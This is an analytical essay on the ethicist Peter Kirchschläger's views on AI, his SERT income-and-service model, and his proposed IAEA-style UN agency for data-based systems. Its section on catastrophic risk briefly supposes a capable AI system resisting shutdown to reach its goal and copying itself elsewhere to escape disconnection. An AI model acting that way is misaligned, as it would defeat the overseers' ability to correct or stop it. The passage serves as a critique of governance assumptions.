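Kirchschläger avoids the term "artificial intelligence" or puts "so-called" in front of it. He prefers "data-based systems" because the systems generate, collect and process large amounts of data and act on the results. In the 2022 article he calls superintelligence "Super-DS". The former Australian judge Michael Kirby explains the preference in his endorsement of the 2021 book. He says that people who use the usual name are assuming that machines can think, which is the question at issue. Kirchschläger also worries that people who believe a machine is intelligent will trust it too much and give it tasks it cannot handle.

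Kirchschläger accepts that machines have some kinds of intelligence. In a 2023 interview with the Vorarlberger KirchenBlatt, *Bei Maschinen gibt es keine Rede von Seele*, he said that they surpass people at calculating and at handling large amounts of data quickly. In the 2024 essay he wrote that they are better than doctors at recognising medical images. He denies them emotional and social intelligence and moral capability. His example is a care robot that cries when a patient cries. He argues that nobody would call its tears real, and that the same robot would slap the patient if trained to.

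AI has since advanced in ways that the name "data-based" describes poorly. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, enough for a gold medal. They had to write full proofs, and the problems were new, so the models cannot have copied the solutions from their training data. "Data-based" is still true of how developers made them, but it applies equally well to a supermarket's loyalty-card database and conveys very little about what the models can do.

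In a 2024 essay, Kirchschläger wrote that so-called AI was getting "ever dumber" because it increasingly learned from text it had produced itself. Models can deteriorate if developers train them carelessly on their own output, but the leading models have become much more capable since he wrote the essay.

Kirchschläger's one remaining reply, taken from the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, is that intelligence also depends on how one solves a problem. He could use this to argue that the models solved the Olympiad problems without understanding them. He would then have to explain what human understanding adds to intelligence here, beyond the fact that a human being has it, because a pupil who wrote the same proofs would count as highly intelligent.

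The claim about emotional intelligence can also be read in two ways. If emotional intelligence means having feelings, a mathematical proof is no evidence either way, and Kirchschläger's denial depends on his view that machines are not conscious. If it means noticing that a patient is frightened and responding well, researchers can test it, and he conceded a good deal when he told Kathpress that a robot can simulate emotions so well that he would no longer notice it was a machine.

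None of this affects his argument about freedom. A system could prove every open conjecture in mathematics without having chosen any of its aims, and someone who runs a person over is fully responsible even if they cannot do long division. Kirchschläger could therefore drop the claim that machines are not intelligent and keep everything he says about responsibility. Dropping it might even help him. He wants a UN agency to supervise these systems because he thinks they could endanger humanity, and a name that makes them sound like passive storage does not help him make that case.

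### The 2025 book on work

Kirchschläger has doubts about machine intelligence, but he still expects more tasks to disappear than to emerge, in law as well as in shops, because companies now use machines to replace workers rather than to make their work easier. He contrasts the self-service checkout, which is not meant to help the cashier, with the tractor, which helped the farmer. The tractor is an odd example, since it also replaced a great many farm labourers.

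Newspapers have attributed different forecasts about work to Kirchschläger. In September 2025 the *Tages-Anzeiger* quoted him in a headline as saying that up to 70 per cent of all professional tasks would disappear. Two months later *Der Standard*'s headline was that 50 to 70 per cent of today's schoolchildren would have no work. The second forecast does not follow from the first, because people who lose most of their present tasks may take on others and keep their jobs.

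His answer is the Society-, Entrepreneurship-, Research-Time Model (SERT), which he presents in *Ethics and the Digital Transformation of Human Work* (2025) and had already outlined in his 2023 interview with the Vorarlberger KirchenBlatt. Everyone would receive an income high enough to live in dignity, with or without a paid job. In return, everyone would serve society for the same length of time, called "society time". They would choose their service from a wide range of options, as in Switzerland's civilian service, the alternative for conscripts who refuse military service for reasons of conscience. But people who commit themselves to education, research, innovation or founding a company would serve for less time or not at all.

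An unconditional basic income is paid to everyone, with nothing required in return. SERT would pay more than the basic income Kirchschläger compares it with, but it would add a duty to serve. He still describes it as an "unconditional" separation of income from work, which is accurate only if people who refuse to serve keep their money. The state would then need some other penalty to enforce the duty. If those who refused lost the money, SERT would be closer to the "participation income" that the British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed in the 1990s, to be paid in return for some contribution to society.

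The exemptions are the most doubtful part. Kirchschläger wants them as incentives for research and enterprise, but the people best placed to use them already have education, savings or connections. A cashier who lost her job to a self-service checkout might spend her society time in a care home, while the founder of the company that built the checkout would be excused. Kirchschläger could reply that education counts too, so the cashier could go back to college instead. That would help her less if she is fifty-eight, or has children or parents to look after. He could answer much of this objection by exempting people who care for relatives, or by exempting nobody.

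## The proposed UN agency and his public role

Kirchschläger wants governments to regulate AI by making human rights binding for all data-based systems and setting up an International Data-Based Systems Agency (IDA) at the United Nations to enforce this. He models the agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

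He cites his 2021 book as the source of the proposal and worked out the details in several papers from 2024. Others had already suggested a world body for AI, including Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith, who proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization in 2018. His version stands out for its basis in human rights and for how much power he would give the agency.

### Why he wants an agency

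In *Securing a Future for Humanity and the Planet in Times of “AI”* (2025), Kirchschläger sorts existing efforts to govern AI into three groups with mocking names. "The sermons" are declarations and guidelines, "the locals" are national and regional laws such as the European Union's AI Act, and "the international players" are rival proposals for a world body. He concludes that none of them can stop a violation of human rights, force technology companies to change their practices or hold anyone to account.

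That criticism is fair to the declarations but too harsh on the AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and allows fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. His better argument against relying on regional laws is that they leave people elsewhere unprotected from the same products.

One rival proposal is modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Kirchschläger rejects it because the IPCC's experts inform governments but cannot compel them to act. Another is modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets common standards for air traffic and audits how states apply them. He doubts that a self-contained industry like aviation is comparable to a technology used in almost every field. But the nuclear industry is at least as self-contained, so this objection also counts against his own model.

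His demand for human rights-based systems is strict. In the 2025 article, he argues that a system's benefits can never make up for a violation. If the makers of a program had misused patients' data, for example, its more precise classification of tumours would not make up for that. In *Securing a peaceful, sustainable, and humane future* (*Data & Policy*, 2024), he also calls for a precautionary approach and for stronger human rights instruments specifically for these systems.

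Human rights law lets states interfere with privacy for a good enough reason, such as tracing an epidemic. IDA's staff would still have to decide which reasons are good enough, and governments disagree about that.

### What IDA could do

Kirchschläger published the most detailed plan for the agency in *An International Data-Based Systems Agency IDA* (2024), in the journal *Philosophies*. Much of the plan's legal language closely follows the IAEA's founding statute, including the inspectors' right of access at all times to all places and data. But he adds several powers that the IAEA has never had.

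| Power | IDA, as Kirchschläger proposes it | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Could permit or forbid projects | Cannot forbid research |
| Approval | Would decide which systems may enter the market | Leaves the licensing of nuclear plants to national regulators |
| Inspection | Could examine design, production and use, by states and companies | Inspects under agreements with individual states |
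| Shutdown | Could call for a system to be disconnected | Cannot close a plant |
| Fines | A percentage of a state's budget or a company's pre-tax profit | None |
| Reporting | To UN members, the General Assembly and the Security Council | The same |

Kirchschläger's most frequent example is a photo app that can produce sexualised images of children. The company would have to submit the app to IDA before selling it, and IDA would refuse to approve it. He expects that most companies would therefore never develop such an app, just as drug makers avoid products they know a regulator will reject. If the company sold it anyway, IDA would first demand a correction, then call for the app to be disconnected and impose a fine.

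A company that makes a loss, as many AI start-ups do, would pay no fine. The EU avoids this problem by basing its fines on turnover.

IDA would also have far more products to consider than a medicines regulator does. The United States typically approves around fifty new drugs a year, whereas developers release new software every day, and almost any of it may now contain a data-based system. IDA could not examine all of it in advance, so it would probably have to concentrate on the most dangerous systems and leave the rest to national authorities, which Kirchschläger says IDA should support.

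The proposal's legal basis is also thin. He wants a UN resolution to adopt IDA's statute, but General Assembly resolutions do not generally bind states, so governments would have to ratify the statute before inspectors could enter their data centres or fine them. Few parliaments seem likely to accept a fine set as a share of the national budget. And if IDA reported the United States or China, whose companies he criticises most, to the Security Council, either country could veto any measure against itself.

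He considers the plan realistic because humanity has restrained itself before. In the 2025 article he says states massively restricted nuclear research after the bomb, mostly because of international rules and the IAEA. This is generous to the IAEA. Its inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in 1992, but North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows some states, including the United States and China, to have nuclear weapons, and they do not have to open their military programmes to the IAEA.

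His other precedent is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which states phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It worked very well, but only a few companies made these chemicals and substitutes were being developed.

### Copying and hiding software

In June 2023 Ian Stewart, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, published "Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The main difficulty is that AI models, unlike nuclear material, can be copied. Nuclear inspectors weigh uranium and plutonium, seal containers and install cameras. The IAEA assumes that a first bomb takes about eight kilograms of plutonium, which is hard to make. A trained AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy onto a few hard drives, and the original will still be there when inspectors arrive.

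Three remarks in Kirchschläger's *Philosophies* article come close to a reply to Stewart, although he does not answer Stewart by name. Data-based systems need electricity and a flow of data, and someone can cut off either. They also leave traces while they run, which can help investigators find out who is responsible.

These remarks are convincing for a chatbot that millions of people reach through one company's data centres, but much less so for a model that its developer has published for download. Thousands of people may then run it on their own computers without an internet connection, and no agency could cut off the power to all of them. The traces would also stay on those computers.

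His point about electricity could be the start of a better answer. Training the most powerful models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and both the chips and the buildings that house them are much easier to find than a file. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that such chips should regularly save a record of what they are training, so that inspectors could check it later. An agency that supervised large training runs this way would be much more like the IAEA. But the nuclear model fits only these large runs. Kirchschläger wants the same agency to cover the photo app, which needs far less computing power and would escape this supervision.

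For the photo app, control over markets seems more promising. Robert Trager and colleagues suggested in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that an international body should certify countries whose AI rules meet a common standard, and that members should refuse to trade AI products with uncertified countries. They based this partly on ICAO, the model that Kirchschläger rejects. The scheme could start without American or Chinese consent, since companies would have a reason to comply once enough large markets had joined.

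### Who supports it

At the launch of his latest book in November 2026, Kirchschläger spoke of "global momentum" for his two demands. *Wir sind ‹KI› nicht einmal egal!*, the University of Lucerne's report on the event, lists UN Secretary-General António Guterres, the Dalai Lama, Popes Francis and Leo XIV, Bill Gates and OpenAI head Sam Altman as supporters of both, though most of them said something narrower. The report also says that UN member states are working to realise the demands, but does not name any of these states.

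The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, are the well-known supporters closest to his position. In May 2023 they called for "a new international AI safety agency", with the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as models, and wanted AI to be used in line with human rights treaties. The University of Lucerne's notice about an interview with him, *ETH Zukunftsblog*, presents this as support for IDA. Kirchschläger goes further in the 2024 *Data & Policy* article and says that the Elders took both suggestions from his 2021 book. They may have, but the passage he quotes does not mention him, IDA or the approval of products. The Elders also propose a different route in it, a treaty drafted by the UN's International Law Commission.

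Guterres said in June 2023 that he would be "favorable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. In the Security Council a month later, he welcomed calls for a new UN body and named ICAO and the IPCC as possible models alongside the IAEA. So he supported some UN body, possibly of a kind Kirchschläger considers inadequate. His advisory body on AI did not recommend an agency in its 2024 final report, though it thought one might become necessary if the risks grew. In 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments, an arrangement much closer to the IPCC than to the IAEA. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026.

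**Pope Francis** urged states to adopt a binding international treaty to regulate the development and use of AI in his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024, which Kirchschläger cites. He thought international organisations could help to coordinate and enforce such agreements, but he did not ask for a new agency.

**Pope Leo XIV**'s position is less clear. An August 2026 Kathpress article based on an interview with Kirchschläger states that both demands appear in Leo's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, published in May, but it quotes no passage. To support this claim, the encyclical would have to call for a new international body with supervisory powers, not just for human rights and international cooperation. The article also goes beyond Francis's message in saying that he expressly supported IDA, so the claim about Leo is best treated as Kirchschläger's interpretation.

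Altman did call for a body like the IAEA, but for a different purpose. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), he and two OpenAI colleagues proposed an international authority that could inspect and audit AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. It would focus on existential risk and leave other questions to individual countries, and companies could develop weaker models without licences or audits. The authority would therefore not cover Kirchschläger's photo app.

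The Dalai Lama appears to support both demands by name, although Kirchschläger's source is IDA's own website. In the 2025 article he also quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who wants "something like the International Atomic Energy Agency". But Suleyman adds that it should avoid overreach and mediate between national licensing systems, a much narrower role than deciding what may be sold worldwide.

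In 2023, several people took a real interest in an IAEA for AI, for very different reasons. Their interest shows that Kirchschläger's idea is not eccentric, but it is poor evidence of support for IDA itself, and none of them can vote to create the agency.

### Dominismus and the 2026 book

In *Ethik der «KI»* ("Ethics of 'AI'"), published by Mohr Siebeck in 2026, Kirchschläger introduces the word *Dominismus* for a situation in which a few multinational technology companies have taken technological progress "hostage" to increase their profits and power. According to the University of Lucerne's report on the launch, he thinks these companies manipulate and dominate how people think, feel, decide, communicate and act, and exploit the planet. He does not oppose technological progress itself and mentions new medicines as one of its benefits.

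In an interview for the Austrian magazine *News*, Kromp's *Peter G. Kirchschläger* (2026), he says that companies spend heavily on lobbying. Politicians also face threats that they will get less attention on search engines, social media and chatbots before the next election, so few dare to regulate. He points out that even a yoghurt has to meet conditions before anyone may sell it.

The idea is close to what the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff, whom he cites, calls surveillance capitalism, in which companies collect data about people to predict and influence what they do. Kirchschläger puts more emphasis on power as an aim in itself and includes the environmental damage. This makes his term broader but harder to test, because a desire to dominate humanity is much harder to prove than the fact that a handful of companies control the leading models, which is fairly easy to show. He does not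 really need the claim about motives, since such concentrated power would be a good reason for supervision even if everyone involved meant well.

*Dominismus* is also hard to reconcile with his list of supporters. He accuses technology companies of "ethicswashing" (making ethical promises for show) and told Kathpress in November 2026 that one should always compare words with deeds. If he applied this to Altman, he would have to ask what OpenAI has done to help create the agency Altman called for.

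Renate Kromp, who conducted the *News* interview, writes that Kirchschläger also calls for AI-free classrooms because the companies want control. He told her that using chatbots more exposes people more to manipulation, and that thinking for oneself trains the brain. When she asked if it would have been wrong to have a chatbot summarise his book, he said it would have made her complicit in human rights violations and environmental destruction. Heinzer (2026) reports in *ethisch vs. künstlich* that Kirchschläger gave similar advice on a Lucerne radio station: "Think for yourselves!"

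There is a good case for this in essay writing, because pupils who have a chatbot write their essays get little practice in making an argument. The case for it as protection against manipulation is weaker, since pupils will use the same systems at home, and a teacher could use a chatbot in class to show how confident its mistakes can sound. A ban on handing in chatbot-written work would address the first concern and still allow such lessons.

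### Catastrophic risk

In 2024 Kirchschläger and the policy researcher Shamira Ahmed wrote *Governing Global Existential AI Risks*, a brief for the think tanks that advise the G20 group of large economies. They argue that the potential dangers of data-based systems exceed those of nuclear weapons. They acknowledge "disparities" between the two technologies but recommend an agency modelled on the IAEA. In November 2026, however, Kirchschläger told Kromp that technology companies spread doomsday scenarios in their own business interest.

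The two statements seem compatible. A warning may be true even if a company profits from it, for instance because it makes the product sound powerful or distracts from harm the product is already doing.

Kirchschläger and the companies also seem to have different dangers in mind. When companies talk about the end of the world, they often mean that people could lose control of a very capable system. That is not among the ten global dangers Kirchschläger lists in the 2025 article. His list includes poverty, environmental damage, disinformation, cyberattacks and automated weapons, all of which he blames on people who build or use the systems badly or fail to regulate them. If this is what he means by existential risk, he can consistently demand an IAEA for AI and dismiss stories about machines taking over.

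But he still has two problems. The first is that he draws support from two men who run AI companies. He repeatedly quotes Elon Musk's remark that AI is "far more dangerous than nukes" to show how serious the danger is, and he counts Altman as a supporter, although Altman wants an agency precisely because of superintelligence. If their warnings are a sales pitch, he should not use them as evidence.

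The second is that people could lose control of a machine that has no will of its own. In the 2025 article Kirchschläger himself writes that a self-driving car could give itself the rule of arriving as fast as possible, even if this harms people. A much more capable system with such a goal could do more damage and might be harder to stop, particularly if switching it off would prevent it from reaching the goal. He said at the book launch that "AI" is not even indifferent to us, meaning that it cannot care about anything, but the car in his example cannot care either and could still harm people.

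In his design for IDA, Kirchschläger relies on disconnection as a last resort. He assumes that people will notice the problem in time and that the system will not have copied itself elsewhere. An agency meant to prevent something worse than nuclear war would need to test these assumptions before a system was released. His approval procedure could include such tests, so he could add this danger to his list without changing much else.

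### His offices and the Geneva summit

Kirchschläger holds several public offices, all of them advisory. He is president of the Swiss Federal Ethics Committee on Non-Human Biotechnology (EKAH), which advises the government on genetic engineering and other biotechnology involving animals, plants and microbes. In 2024, the committee's series included his study of what the state should do when animal vaccines are not profitable enough for companies to develop.

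Some profiles shorten the committee's name, which makes the office sound much bigger. Tech Policy Press' *Peter G. Kirchschlaeger*, a contributor page on an American website about technology and democracy, calls him "President of the Swiss Federal Ethics Committee". A reader could easily conclude that he heads a national body for all ethical questions, including AI. The University of Lucerne's *Peter G. Kirchschläger* gives the full name. It also lists his one public office directly about digital technology, president of the ethics advisory board for the city of Lucerne's "smart city" projects.

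On 18 August 2026, Pope Leo XIV named Kirchschläger one of twelve new consultors to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, the Vatican department that deals with economic justice, migration, the environment and peace. The appointment is for five years, according to Carrie Gates's *Two Notre Dame faculty members and University Trustee appointed by Pope Leo* (2026). The other new consultors include a Ugandan priest who teaches theology and peace studies and the head of an American investment firm.

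Adibuah (2026) explains in *Leo appoints 12 consultors to human development dicastery* that consultors occasionally meet members of the department and give expert advice. They do not make Vatican policy or speak for the pope. Kirchschläger told Kathpress that he wants to contribute mainly on the regulation of AI, and that rich countries should stop using development aid to promote their own economies. The appointment gives him a regular opportunity to argue for IDA inside the Vatican, but it does not mean that Leo has adopted the proposal.

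Kirchschläger needs a government to back the proposed agency, and he hopes to find one at the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. He calls the summit a unique historic opportunity for a state, together with the international community, to ensure that data-based systems serve everyone. Earlier AI summits ended in non-binding declarations, and he lists the first, the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, among what he calls "sermons". The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in 2025, even though it was non-binding. A more realistic aim for Geneva would be to have one or more governments promise to ask the UN General Assembly for treaty negotiations, which is roughly what the Elders suggested in 2023.
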